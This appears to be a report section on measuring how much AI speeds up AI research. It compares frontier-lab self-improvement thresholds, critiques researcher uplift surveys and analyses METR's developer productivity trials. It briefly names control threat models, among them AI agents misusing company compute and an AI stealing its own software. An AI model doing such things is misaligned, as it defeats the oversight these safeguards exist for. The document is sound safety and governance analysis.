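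Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines these safeguards and that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached the level. The critique adds that the GPT-5.5 documentation lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to address new laws and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

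Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no countermeasures. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at comparable cost. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews for advanced machine-learning research to large-scale internal deployments, which matters because a company can speed up its research with a model it never releases.

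In April 2026 Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, reports that the company also merged machine-learning research and misalignment into a single risk area. The review welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. A word like "substantially" makes this worse, because two careful people could disagree about whether a 1.6-fold speed-up crosses the threshold.

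### Proposals from outside the companies

Davidson, writing for Forethought in March 2025, considered AI dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. He argued that this would probably require AI to automate over 75% of research tasks, and that progress might become much faster soon afterwards. His warning sign is software progress at twice the 2020–2023 pace. A company reaches it by making three years' worth of progress in 18 months if AI is plausibly the cause, or one year's worth in six months if AI is very likely the cause.

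AI might speed up research too suddenly for the measured speedup to give enough warning, so Davidson added a test of whether AI can do many research tasks on its own. A company that sees either warning sign should pause unless it has protections such as security against state attackers and an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions.

Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, governments and civil society. A company reaches the automation threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power. AI agents meet the rapid-improvement threshold when they could reach catastrophic capabilities within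 about a year, using less than 100 times the training compute of the leading developers and help from only a handful of people. By then the company should disclose new catastrophic risks to its government quickly and protect its software from theft, including by the AI itself. The paper describes both thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action.

The automation threshold is 50% of technical staff. It may be close, since the median OpenAI researcher valued the best coding agents at 40% of the team's headcount.

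| Threshold | Quantity | Factor | Baseline | Duration | Do forecasts count? | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective compute of the world's best model | 2 | Average of 2018–2024 | One year | Yes | Security against theft by states |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | 2 | Expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI help | None for the present rate | Yes | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay if clearly ahead |
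| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | None | Researchers in 2024 | None | No | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time per model generation | 5 | 2024 | Several months | No | Halt until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress | "Substantial" | Historical rates | None | No | Safety review, including for large internal deployments |
| Davidson, warning sign | Software progress | 2 | 2020–2023 | 18 months, or 6 if AI is very likely the cause | No | Pause unless protected |
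| Clymer and colleagues, automation | Value of AI agents | More than half of technical staff | Same company without agents | None | No | Understanding of the research; detection of misused compute |
| Clymer and colleagues, rapid improvement | Time to catastrophic capabilities | None | None | About a year | Yes | Disclosure to government; strong security |

### Why a factor of two

Anthropic wants its threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but no calculation gives a precise number for that. The choice is a compromise between raising false alarms and raising the alarm too late.

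If the threshold were a factor of 1.5, a company would often raise the alarm for reasons other than AI speeding up its research. A single invention can speed up progress by that much, as reasoning models seem to have done. Measurement is also too imprecise for a threshold that low. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company at 1.5 could easily be mistaken for one at 2, or for one where little had changed.

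A threshold of five times the old pace would rarely give a false alarm, but it could be crossed very late. With the formulas of the previous section and a labour exponent of 0.5, overall progress runs 1.5 times as fast at a researcher uplift of 3 to 4, twice as fast at 6 to 9, and five times as fast only at about 50 to 80. If compute is a stronger bottleneck, a company might never reach the threshold. With the substitution parameter at −0.5, overall progress can't exceed about three times its old pace, even if AI does all the research. OpenAI would then have to recognise the Critical level by its other indicator, the superhuman research-scientist agent, which requires much more judgement to assess.

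Davidson's numbers look similar to Anthropic's but are stricter, because they refer to software progress alone. If training compute grows as before and accounts for a third to a half of overall progress, his warning sign corresponds to overall progress at 1.5 to 1.7 times the old pace, and his danger level to 2 to 2.3 times. Anthropic's threshold is therefore roughly at Davidson's danger level.

The faster the multiplier grows, the less time a threshold gives a company to prepare. If the multiplier doubles every year, it takes 16 months to go from 2 to 5, and 21 months to go from 1.5 to 5. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need over two years of preparation, so a company that started at either point would not have most of them ready when the multiplier reached 5. A multiplier of 2 is a sensible deadline for having strong safeguards ready, so work on them should start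 earlier. Anthropic writes that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. A multiplier of 1.5 would be a natural choice for one, since a false alarm that triggered only those safeguards would do little harm.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on a capability index from 2021 to 2023, gained 22 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and now gain 33. Progress is now 2.2 times as fast as in 2021–2023, 1.5 times as fast as in 2024–2025, and about 1.9 times as fast as the average over all five years. If the threshold is 2, whether the company has crossed it depends on which period is used as the baseline.

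Under Anthropic's July wording, whether the company has passed the threshold depends on whether AI contributed significantly in 2024 and 2025. If it didn't, the baseline is 22 points a year, the fastest extended rate without significant AI contribution, and the company would have to reach 44 to double it. If it did, those years don't count and the baseline falls to 15 points a year, which the company has already doubled by passing 30. The policy doesn't define "significant", so the company can reach either conclusion in good faith.

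AI can hardly have contributed to an early baseline, but the company has probably gained staff, chips and better methods since then, and these inflate the ratio. A more recent baseline reduces this problem, but AI may already have been helping by then, which would make the ratio too small. Anthropic uses the fastest past rate as its baseline. This makes false alarms less likely but delays real ones somewhat, because measured progress is uneven and the fastest of several periods is usually fast partly by luck.

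Whichever baseline period a company chooses, it should keep that period fixed. If the pace of progress grew by 30% every year and the company always compared it with the pace two years earlier, the ratio would always be about 1.7. It would never cross a threshold of 2, even though progress would be about 14 times as fast after ten years. A company could avoid most of these problems by fixing two baselines in advance, one early and one recent, and publishing the ratio for each.

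### How long a speed-up must last

Requiring a speed-up to last protects against flukes, but it delays the warning. Suppose again that the pace doubles every year, this time smoothly. The average pace over any 18 months is then well below the pace at the end. By the time the company has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months, its current pace is 3.2 times the baseline, above the 3 that Davidson considers dangerous. His shorter test, one year's worth in six months, would give the warning at about 2.4. This is a good reason to prefer the shorter test, even though it requires more confidence that AI is the cause.

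Anthropic applies its requirement of three model generations only to the past rate. The present doubling has no minimum duration, so the company can act on early signs. However, the length of a generation depends on how often a company releases models. Three generations span two or three years if it releases a major model every year, but may span less than half a year if it releases one every two months. A short burst of progress could then qualify as extended, and its rate would become the one the company has to double.

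### Expected progress and plausible causes

The word "expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold crossed before its current models show a doubling, which is useful because benchmark scores lag behind the research. But Anthropic doesn't specify how soon it must expect the doubling or how confident it must be. One company might say it expects a doubling when it sees a 40% chance of one within a year, while another might wait until it was nearly certain about its next model. Outsiders can't check either forecast without knowing about models still in training.

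Because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, a doubling that has already happened satisfies that condition even if the forecast is pessimistic. But under the condition about the future trend, a company could find that AI had doubled its progress, predict that the speed-up was about to level off, and conclude that it had not crossed the threshold. Before July, it would have had to argue that further acceleration was impossible.

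Saying that a doubling is plausibly attributable to AI takes much less evidence than saying that AI caused it. The lower standard is appropriate for a warning, since nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Davidson wants a company to pause at least temporarily while it investigates the cause. Anthropic's "substantially" is less clear, since it could mean most of the speed-up or a good part of it. It also doesn't specify how to count extra chips that a company bought because AI had made its researchers faster.

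This lenient test is also in tension with the demand for double the rate expected without AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. If "the rate we'd expect" means a continuation of the old trend, the ratio is 2 and the company has crossed the threshold. But if it means the pace the company would have now without AI, the ratio is only about 1.7, and progress would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old pace for the ratio to be 2. On that second reading, if AI caused only half of the increase, the ratio would stay below 2 however fast progress became.

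In explaining the July change, Anthropic compares progress with what it would be without advanced AI tools, which suggests the stricter reading. But on that reading the plausible attribution test would be almost redundant, because a company could not pass the comparison unless AI had caused more than half of the increase. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by stating which rate it means and publishing its estimate of progress without AI next to the rate it observes.

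## Asking researchers how much faster they work

The easiest way to estimate how fast research would go without AI is to ask researchers. A survey can reach hundreds of them within days, including some who use models that outsiders have never seen. Each respondent compares a recent week or month with an imagined one without AI and gives the difference as a number. The surveyors combine these answers into one figure for individual output, which they then have to convert into an estimate of the company's progress.

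Researchers' answers usually vary a lot, so the method of combining them matters. If three researchers answer 1.5, 2 and 12, the median is 2, the mean is 5.2 and the geometric mean is 3.3. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a median productivity gain of 2 and a mean above 3 from a group of fewer than 20 employees who used its model Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. In a group of 18, one person who answers 20 instead of 2 raises the mean by 1 and may not change the median.

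### How the wording changes the answer

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Over a third were academics or PhD students, and most of the others were software engineers (87), researchers (71), or founders and managers (48). METR asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, which is a question about speed. It also asked about the value of their work in three ways:

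- How many months would they have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, would their team have to hire to replace them?
- What fraction of the value would they have produced without AI?

The median answer was 3 for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 for value. If we read these numbers as researcher uplift, with the same middling assumptions as before, 1.4 means overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast, and 3 means it is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The same people's answers about the same month can therefore imply either a negligible speed-up or one that would justify an early warning.

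Researchers give higher answers when asked about speed than when asked about value, mainly because people with AI take on extra work of lower value, like the engineer who spent her saved time on more code. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and gets no help from AI with the rest of their work. Their speed-up for the week is 3.9. Speed can also understate the gain when AI lets people do valuable work that they could not have done without it. METR expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found.

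The answers to the three value questions were also inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that half of the value would have been missing. METR designed the questions so that these answers would roughly correspond, but they didn't. Converting the answers to a common scale can't explain the mismatch, because the median answer still belongs to the same person after everyone's number is inverted. METR also expected people to say they would need more copies of themselves than months, because a team loses time to coordination, but found no clear sign of this. Respondents were probably fitting a general impression of how useful AI is to each question. Even a careful questionnaire is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 because of its wording alone.

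None of these questions measures a whole company's progress. METR calls the value of one person's work a proxy for that progress, because it leaves out changes in how the company organises itself and anything AI systems contribute on their own. Few employees know enough about their company's chips, experiments and training runs to answer a direct question about its progress.

### What the surveys found

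| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 frontier AI researchers | Pace of AI research, compared with having no AI from after 2022 | Median 1.15 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff | Own productivity with Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher | No one gave it 50% or more after follow-up; one gave no direct answer |
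| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of own work; speed | Medians 1.4–2; 3 |
| April 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Own productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff | Own productivity with Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff | Own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |

The survey from late 2024 is now only of historical interest, because it had just four respondents and the AI systems they were judging mostly suggested code. But they estimated the pace of research itself, whereas respondents in nearly all later surveys estimated their own productivity.

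*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, held 53 detailed interviews and studied records of how they used its coding tool. Engineers said they got more done and could take on tasks outside their usual expertise, but they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to AI.

The figure of 4 for Mythos Preview came from a poll on Anthropic's internal Slack. Greenblatt complained in his post for Redwood Research that Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it, even though outsiders could not test the model and the poll was almost the only direct public evidence about it. He guessed that well-informed employees who had thought about the uplift would put it closer to 1.5.

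METR's survey helps explain the difference. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take without AI. If so, we should compare Anthropic's figure of 4 with METR's speed figure of 3, not with its value figures of 1.4 to 2. The remaining difference is small enough that it could be due to a better model. The uplift in value at Anthropic could then have been around 2 in April, which is closer to Greenblatt's estimate than to the published number.

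By October the answers had reached about 12. The Indian Express describes this as an average, and as twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes it as the upper end of the answers. Infobae adds that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

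METR also had better material, including internal surveys of uplift by team and about 15 interviews with key staff, which Anthropic provided, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found all of this consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but "challenging to interpret". Consistency is a weak test here because, with the formulas used earlier, any true uplift from about 4 to 14 would fit METR's interval for the growth in benchmark scores. The polls could therefore have overstated the uplift threefold without contradicting that interval.

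### METR's review of the February survey

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Claude models had by then reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees' opinions. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

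METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR considered two objections significant. First, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who saw a 1% chance. A 40% chance of automating entry-level research would not support a claim of very low risk. Second, METR doubted that the respondents could judge this well, because developers in its earlier trial had badly misestimated the effect of AI on their own work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge how much more people might get out of a model that they had not used for long.

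METR considered the sample size a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and none had thought the replacement likely, up to about 17% of all staff could still have thought so, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would measure employees' beliefs more precisely, but the bigger doubt is whether those beliefs are correct.

The survey's framing may also have pushed answers downwards. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safeguard level at stake, and told respondents at the start that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor people towards understating what the model could do.

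Five of the 16 initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent them direct messages, and then reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody followed up with the 11 whose answers implied low risk, so any misunderstandings among them would have gone unnoticed. An employee may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to tick it on a form. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this in its report, so METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

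METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Reviewers would have no such public record for a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though the review was published without redactions.

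### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

People misjudge how much AI speeds up their work partly because they forget how long it took before AI. Even developers in METR's 2025 trial, who did some tasks with AI and others without, overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that their work in March 2025 was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. METR notes that this roughly matches what the developers in the trial believed at the time. But the trial measured a slowdown, so the match is better evidence that people's beliefs are consistent than that they are correct.

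The 40-point gap can't serve as a standard correction. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments are from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys are from 2025 or later. Some of the difference must come from better AI. The only study METR knows of that compared beliefs and measurements for the same people is its own trial with 16 developers.

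When people estimate their speed-up, they also count work that they would otherwise have skipped. In Anthropic's August 2025 study, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude was of this kind, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. If such tasks also make up 27% of the hours that an engineer's work would have taken without AI, and are worth nothing, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.5. The true uplift is probably between 1.5 and 2, since people presumably choose extra tasks that have some use.

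Social pressure can bias answers in either direction, depending on what people think the answers are for. A high answer in the February survey could have led to burdensome safeguards and a message from the colleagues running it, while a high answer in a casual poll about the company's newest model has no such consequences and may please the people who built it. This is a reason to be careful when comparing surveys a company runs for safety decisions with polls it runs out of curiosity.

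Enthusiasts are also more likely to answer. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. Suppose a tenth of all engineers have an uplift of 5 and the rest have 1.5. If the first group is five times as likely to respond, it supplies over a third of the answers, and the mean rises from 1.85 to 2.75. The median stays at 1.5, which is a good reason to report it. Enthusiasm has the opposite effect in a controlled trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers who refused to work without AI did not take part, which probably made the measured speed-up too small.

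METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the trial and lowered their answers towards the truth. They may instead have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. We can't tell which from the survey. But if reading one study can noticeably change what people report, differences between companies may partly reflect what their employees have read and heard about AI.

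The very high answers look the least reliable. METR examined the seven people who gave at least 10 for two or more of the value questions. It found public results of the AI-assisted work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted AI agents had, and two gave too little information to judge. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in the quantity of output than in its value. Seven people are too few to discredit Anthropic's 12, particularly as the seven had weaker models, but a company could easily do the same check, since a manager can look at the work.

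### What a better questionnaire would contain

The central question should be about value and should describe the imagined alternative precisely. METR's question about months of equally valuable work is a good choice for individual researchers. For people who understand the idea, asking about labour acceleration across the whole company, as Greenblatt suggests, is closer to what we want to know. Respondents should be free to enter any number. If the question is about the chance of some event, METR recommends letting them enter any percentage or including an option such as "<1%". The title and introduction should not reveal which answer the company hopes for, and any follow-up should include people who gave reassuring answers.

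METR and Greenblatt differ somewhat on whom to ask. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they already make decisions about what AI tools are worth. It also wants a sufficiently large sample. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample. A company can follow both recommendations by running a short survey of all its researchers and separately interviewing a dozen people who know the subject well. The interviews should count for more in estimating the level of uplift, but the company should report the two results separately because the interviewees could include its most committed believers in rapid progress.

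Asking people what they would give up for AI can serve as a check on their estimates of how much faster they work. The median respondent to METR's survey would have sacrificed 29% of a salary to keep AI tools for one month. That is compatible with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries, some people offered more than they earned, and most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer. METR suggests asking employers too, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month, with a probability they know in advance, so that they have a reason to think before naming a price. Respondents should also put a price on other tools, such as the internet or their calendar, because someone who would give up half a salary for a calendar is probably not answering seriously.

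Whatever the company asks, it should publish the exact wording, the number of respondents, how long they had used the model and how long they spent answering. Greenblatt would also like companies to state how large their leaders believe the uplift is, and to say openly if they think a poll means little. He would prefer an outside organisation to run the same survey at every company, which would make the results comparable and reduce the pressure on employees.

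A survey with fixed wording measures changes in uplift better than it measures the level. If people always report three times their true uplift, the error cancels when we divide one answer by another, and a rise from 6 to 12 is a true doubling. If they triple only the gain above 1, the true rise is from about 2.7 to 4.7, a factor of 1.75. Either would be an important change within a few months. But the error may grow as people forget what work was like without AI and take on more tasks that suit it. Anthropic's informal polls are therefore good evidence that its researchers were gaining more from AI in October than in the spring, but poor evidence of how much more.

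Surveying the same people again would help separate real change from a change in who answers. METR's respondents estimated their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. They gave all three numbers in the same survey, so the rise depends partly on their memory. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same participants, which would show whether their reports in 2027 match their forecasts.

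## Running controlled trials

In a controlled trial, people do some of their work without AI, so the experimenter can measure how long it takes instead of relying on estimates. The experimenter lists the tasks and randomly decides, for each one, whether the person doing it may use AI. Because the assignment is random, neither group of tasks should be harder on average, so a difference in time that is too large to be chance must come from AI.

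METR ran a controlled trial in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they thought it had sped them up. When METR ran another trial later that year, so many programmers avoided working without AI that METR did not trust the result.

### What random assignment measures

The result of such a trial is the percentage change in the time that tasks take:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

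If tasks take 90 minutes on average with AI and 120 minutes without it, $S$ is −25%. A negative $S$ means AI saved time. The task speed-up is $1/(1+S)$, or 1.33 here. Some accounts of METR's trials reverse the sign, which makes a slowdown look like a saving.

Programming tasks can take minutes or many hours, so a few hard ones in one group could hide the effect of AI. To reduce this noise, METR asked developers before each coin toss how long the task would take them without AI. It then fitted the equation

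$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the forecast, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affected the time. The change in time is $S = e^{\beta} - 1$. If $\beta$ is 0.174, for example, tasks take 1.19 times as long with AI, so $S$ is 19%. Including the forecasts can't bias the result, because developers made them before they knew whether they could use AI. The logarithms turn the effect into a percentage, so a ten-minute task that takes twelve minutes counts as much as a 100-minute task that takes 120.

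Random assignment determines only whether people may use AI, and people allowed to use it can still choose not to. The estimate also applies only to the people who took part and the tasks they submitted. This mattered little in METR's first trial but a great deal in the second.

Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and a laboratory experiment in which programmers using AI wrote a basic JavaScript web server 55.8% faster. But developers can complete more tasks just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Writing a basic web server is also unlike most programming, and probably resembles many examples in the models' training data. METR avoided both problems by timing real work that developers had defined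 before the coin toss.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. In an interview with McKenzie, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker gives scikit-learn, Transformers and the Haskell compiler as examples. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of up to about two hours, and METR paid them $150 an hour for the work.

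The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without. On tasks with AI they could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, submitted the code to their project's normal review, and reported how long they had spent, including time on any changes the reviewer asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts, and the equation corrects for this. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

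On average, both the developers and outside experts had wrongly expected AI to save time. The developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The forecasts METR collected from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts were even further off, with average predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The measured slowdown came from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it is no guide to how AI affects programmers in late 2026.

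### Why AI made the developers slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and 143 hours of screen recordings in which they labelled what the developer was doing every ten seconds or so. They found evidence for five of them:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best.
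- The projects were large and complex. One developer found that AI made odd changes elsewhere in the code that took time to find and remove.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work.

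Developers could always ignore the AI, so it could slow them down only because their optimism led them to misjudge when to use it.

The evidence for nine other explanations was mixed or missing. Some developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, but those who reported normal use were slowed down about as much. Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, though this could be chance. But those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Waiting for the AI took only about 4% of their time.

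Becker and colleagues found evidence against the other six, most of which were possible flaws in the experiment. Cheating was rare, with AI appearing in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Developers who finished all their tasks were slowed down by 21%. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' reported times.

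Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so a common objection is that they didn't know how to use the tools. But those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. This may mean that long practice helps, but it is only one person, who may also have become worse at working without AI.

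A better objection is that 16 people can't represent programmers in general. The confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about these developers and this kind of work. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that AI might help a lot in small new projects or unfamiliar code. AI research involves both, since researchers often write short, throwaway programs to test ideas. The trial was therefore weak evidence about research at an AI company, even when the tools were new.

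### A participant's account

Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends, he spent 31 hours on 19 tasks, nine with AI and ten without.

He found the agent poor at matching the style of the existing code. When he asked it for large numbers of tests, it didn't follow simple conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then make bizarre mistakes, and he had to start a new session. It also did badly at turning web standards into code. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that wasn't in the standard, because older parts of the standard had similar constants.

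Denicola wondered at first whether METR had been unlucky. Two of his tasks with AI took over four hours each, though he had estimated 30 minutes for one and an hour for the other. But he had also misjudged tasks without AI, including a bug he expected to fix in 20 minutes and fixed in six. Such errors tend to cancel out over 246 tasks, so he trusts the combined result more than his own impressions. He had little experience with agents before the trial because his employer, Google, banned most outside tools, but he doubts this mattered much, since agents were not hard to learn.

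He thought it would be better to run an agent on each of the nine tasks at once and review their work in turn, so that it wouldn't matter if one got stuck. The trial could not test this because developers mostly worked on one task at a time. By the time of the follow-up, many developers were running agents on several tasks at once, which made their time much harder to measure.

### The gap between belief and measurement

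The developers believed they had cut their working time by 20%, which would be a task speed-up of 1.25. The measured speed-up was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. With the same error, a company whose true speed-up was 1.4 would report that it had passed a threshold of 2.

The developers were wrong mainly about AI's average effect on their speed, though they were well placed to estimate it. They had written down how long each task should take and how long it took, and had kept notes on where AI helped. Their forecasts predicted quite well which tasks would take longest. They also had some idea of where AI would help most, because the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings showed no slowdown.

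One reason developers misjudge how much AI speeds them up is that they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. Working with AI can also feel faster than it is. Denicola turned repetitive work into a game of getting the agent to do everything, and found this more fun but no faster. Another developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort". McKenzie suggests that programmers are used to losing track of time, because they do what they regard as their best work while deeply absorbed.

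Becker told McKenzie that companies shouldn't rely much on researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. He said only that these estimates were unreliable, not that they were always too high. That caution is sensible after one trial with 16 people. Developers who later began using AI for whole tasks they would never have attempted without it may misjudge its effect in quite different ways.

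### The follow-up and why METR distrusted it

In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR called this kind of trial promising for early warning of AI research automation. It began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from a more varied set of projects. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common.

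| Trial | Developers | Change in task time | 95% interval | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group by itself shows that AI saved time. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticises posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain. But the change between the trials is harder to explain by chance. Going from 19% more time to 18% less is a 31% fall in task time, with an interval of about 5% to 50% if the two estimates are treated as independent. AI was probably helping these developers more than before, though six of the original 16 didn't return and the tasks were different.

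METR (2026) also thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part, but it thinks the main cause of the refusals was that developers expected more from AI.

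Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon the hard tasks, the ones they finish without AI will be quicker on average, which makes AI look less useful. Some developers also did better or worse work with AI, for example by writing more or fewer tests, so comparing times didn't always compare the same quality of work. Developers who ran several agents often did other work while they waited, so it was unclear how much time to count. If a developer spends 20 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for an hour, the task could count as 20 or 60 minutes, depending on whether she did other useful work while the agent ran.

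### How missing tasks bias the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Her total falls from 20 hours to 14, so AI saves 30% of her time.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, four of which are AI-friendly, and a coin toss decides whether she can use AI on each task she submits to the trial. She doesn't want to risk doing the AI-friendly tasks by hand, so she submits only two of them, along with the other six. Those eight tasks would take 16 hours without AI and 13 hours with it. The experimenter randomizes fairly, records the times correctly, and finds that AI cuts the time by 19%, which is less than it would save across all ten tasks. Adding more developers like her would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

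Now suppose that a fifth of all developers refuse to take part, and that AI saves them 70% of their time. The experimenter still measures a 19% saving, but the saving across all developers is 38%. That is a true speed-up of 1.6, compared with a measured speed-up of 1.2. With these invented numbers, a trial with a result close to the one for METR's returning developers would miss more than half of the gain in speed.

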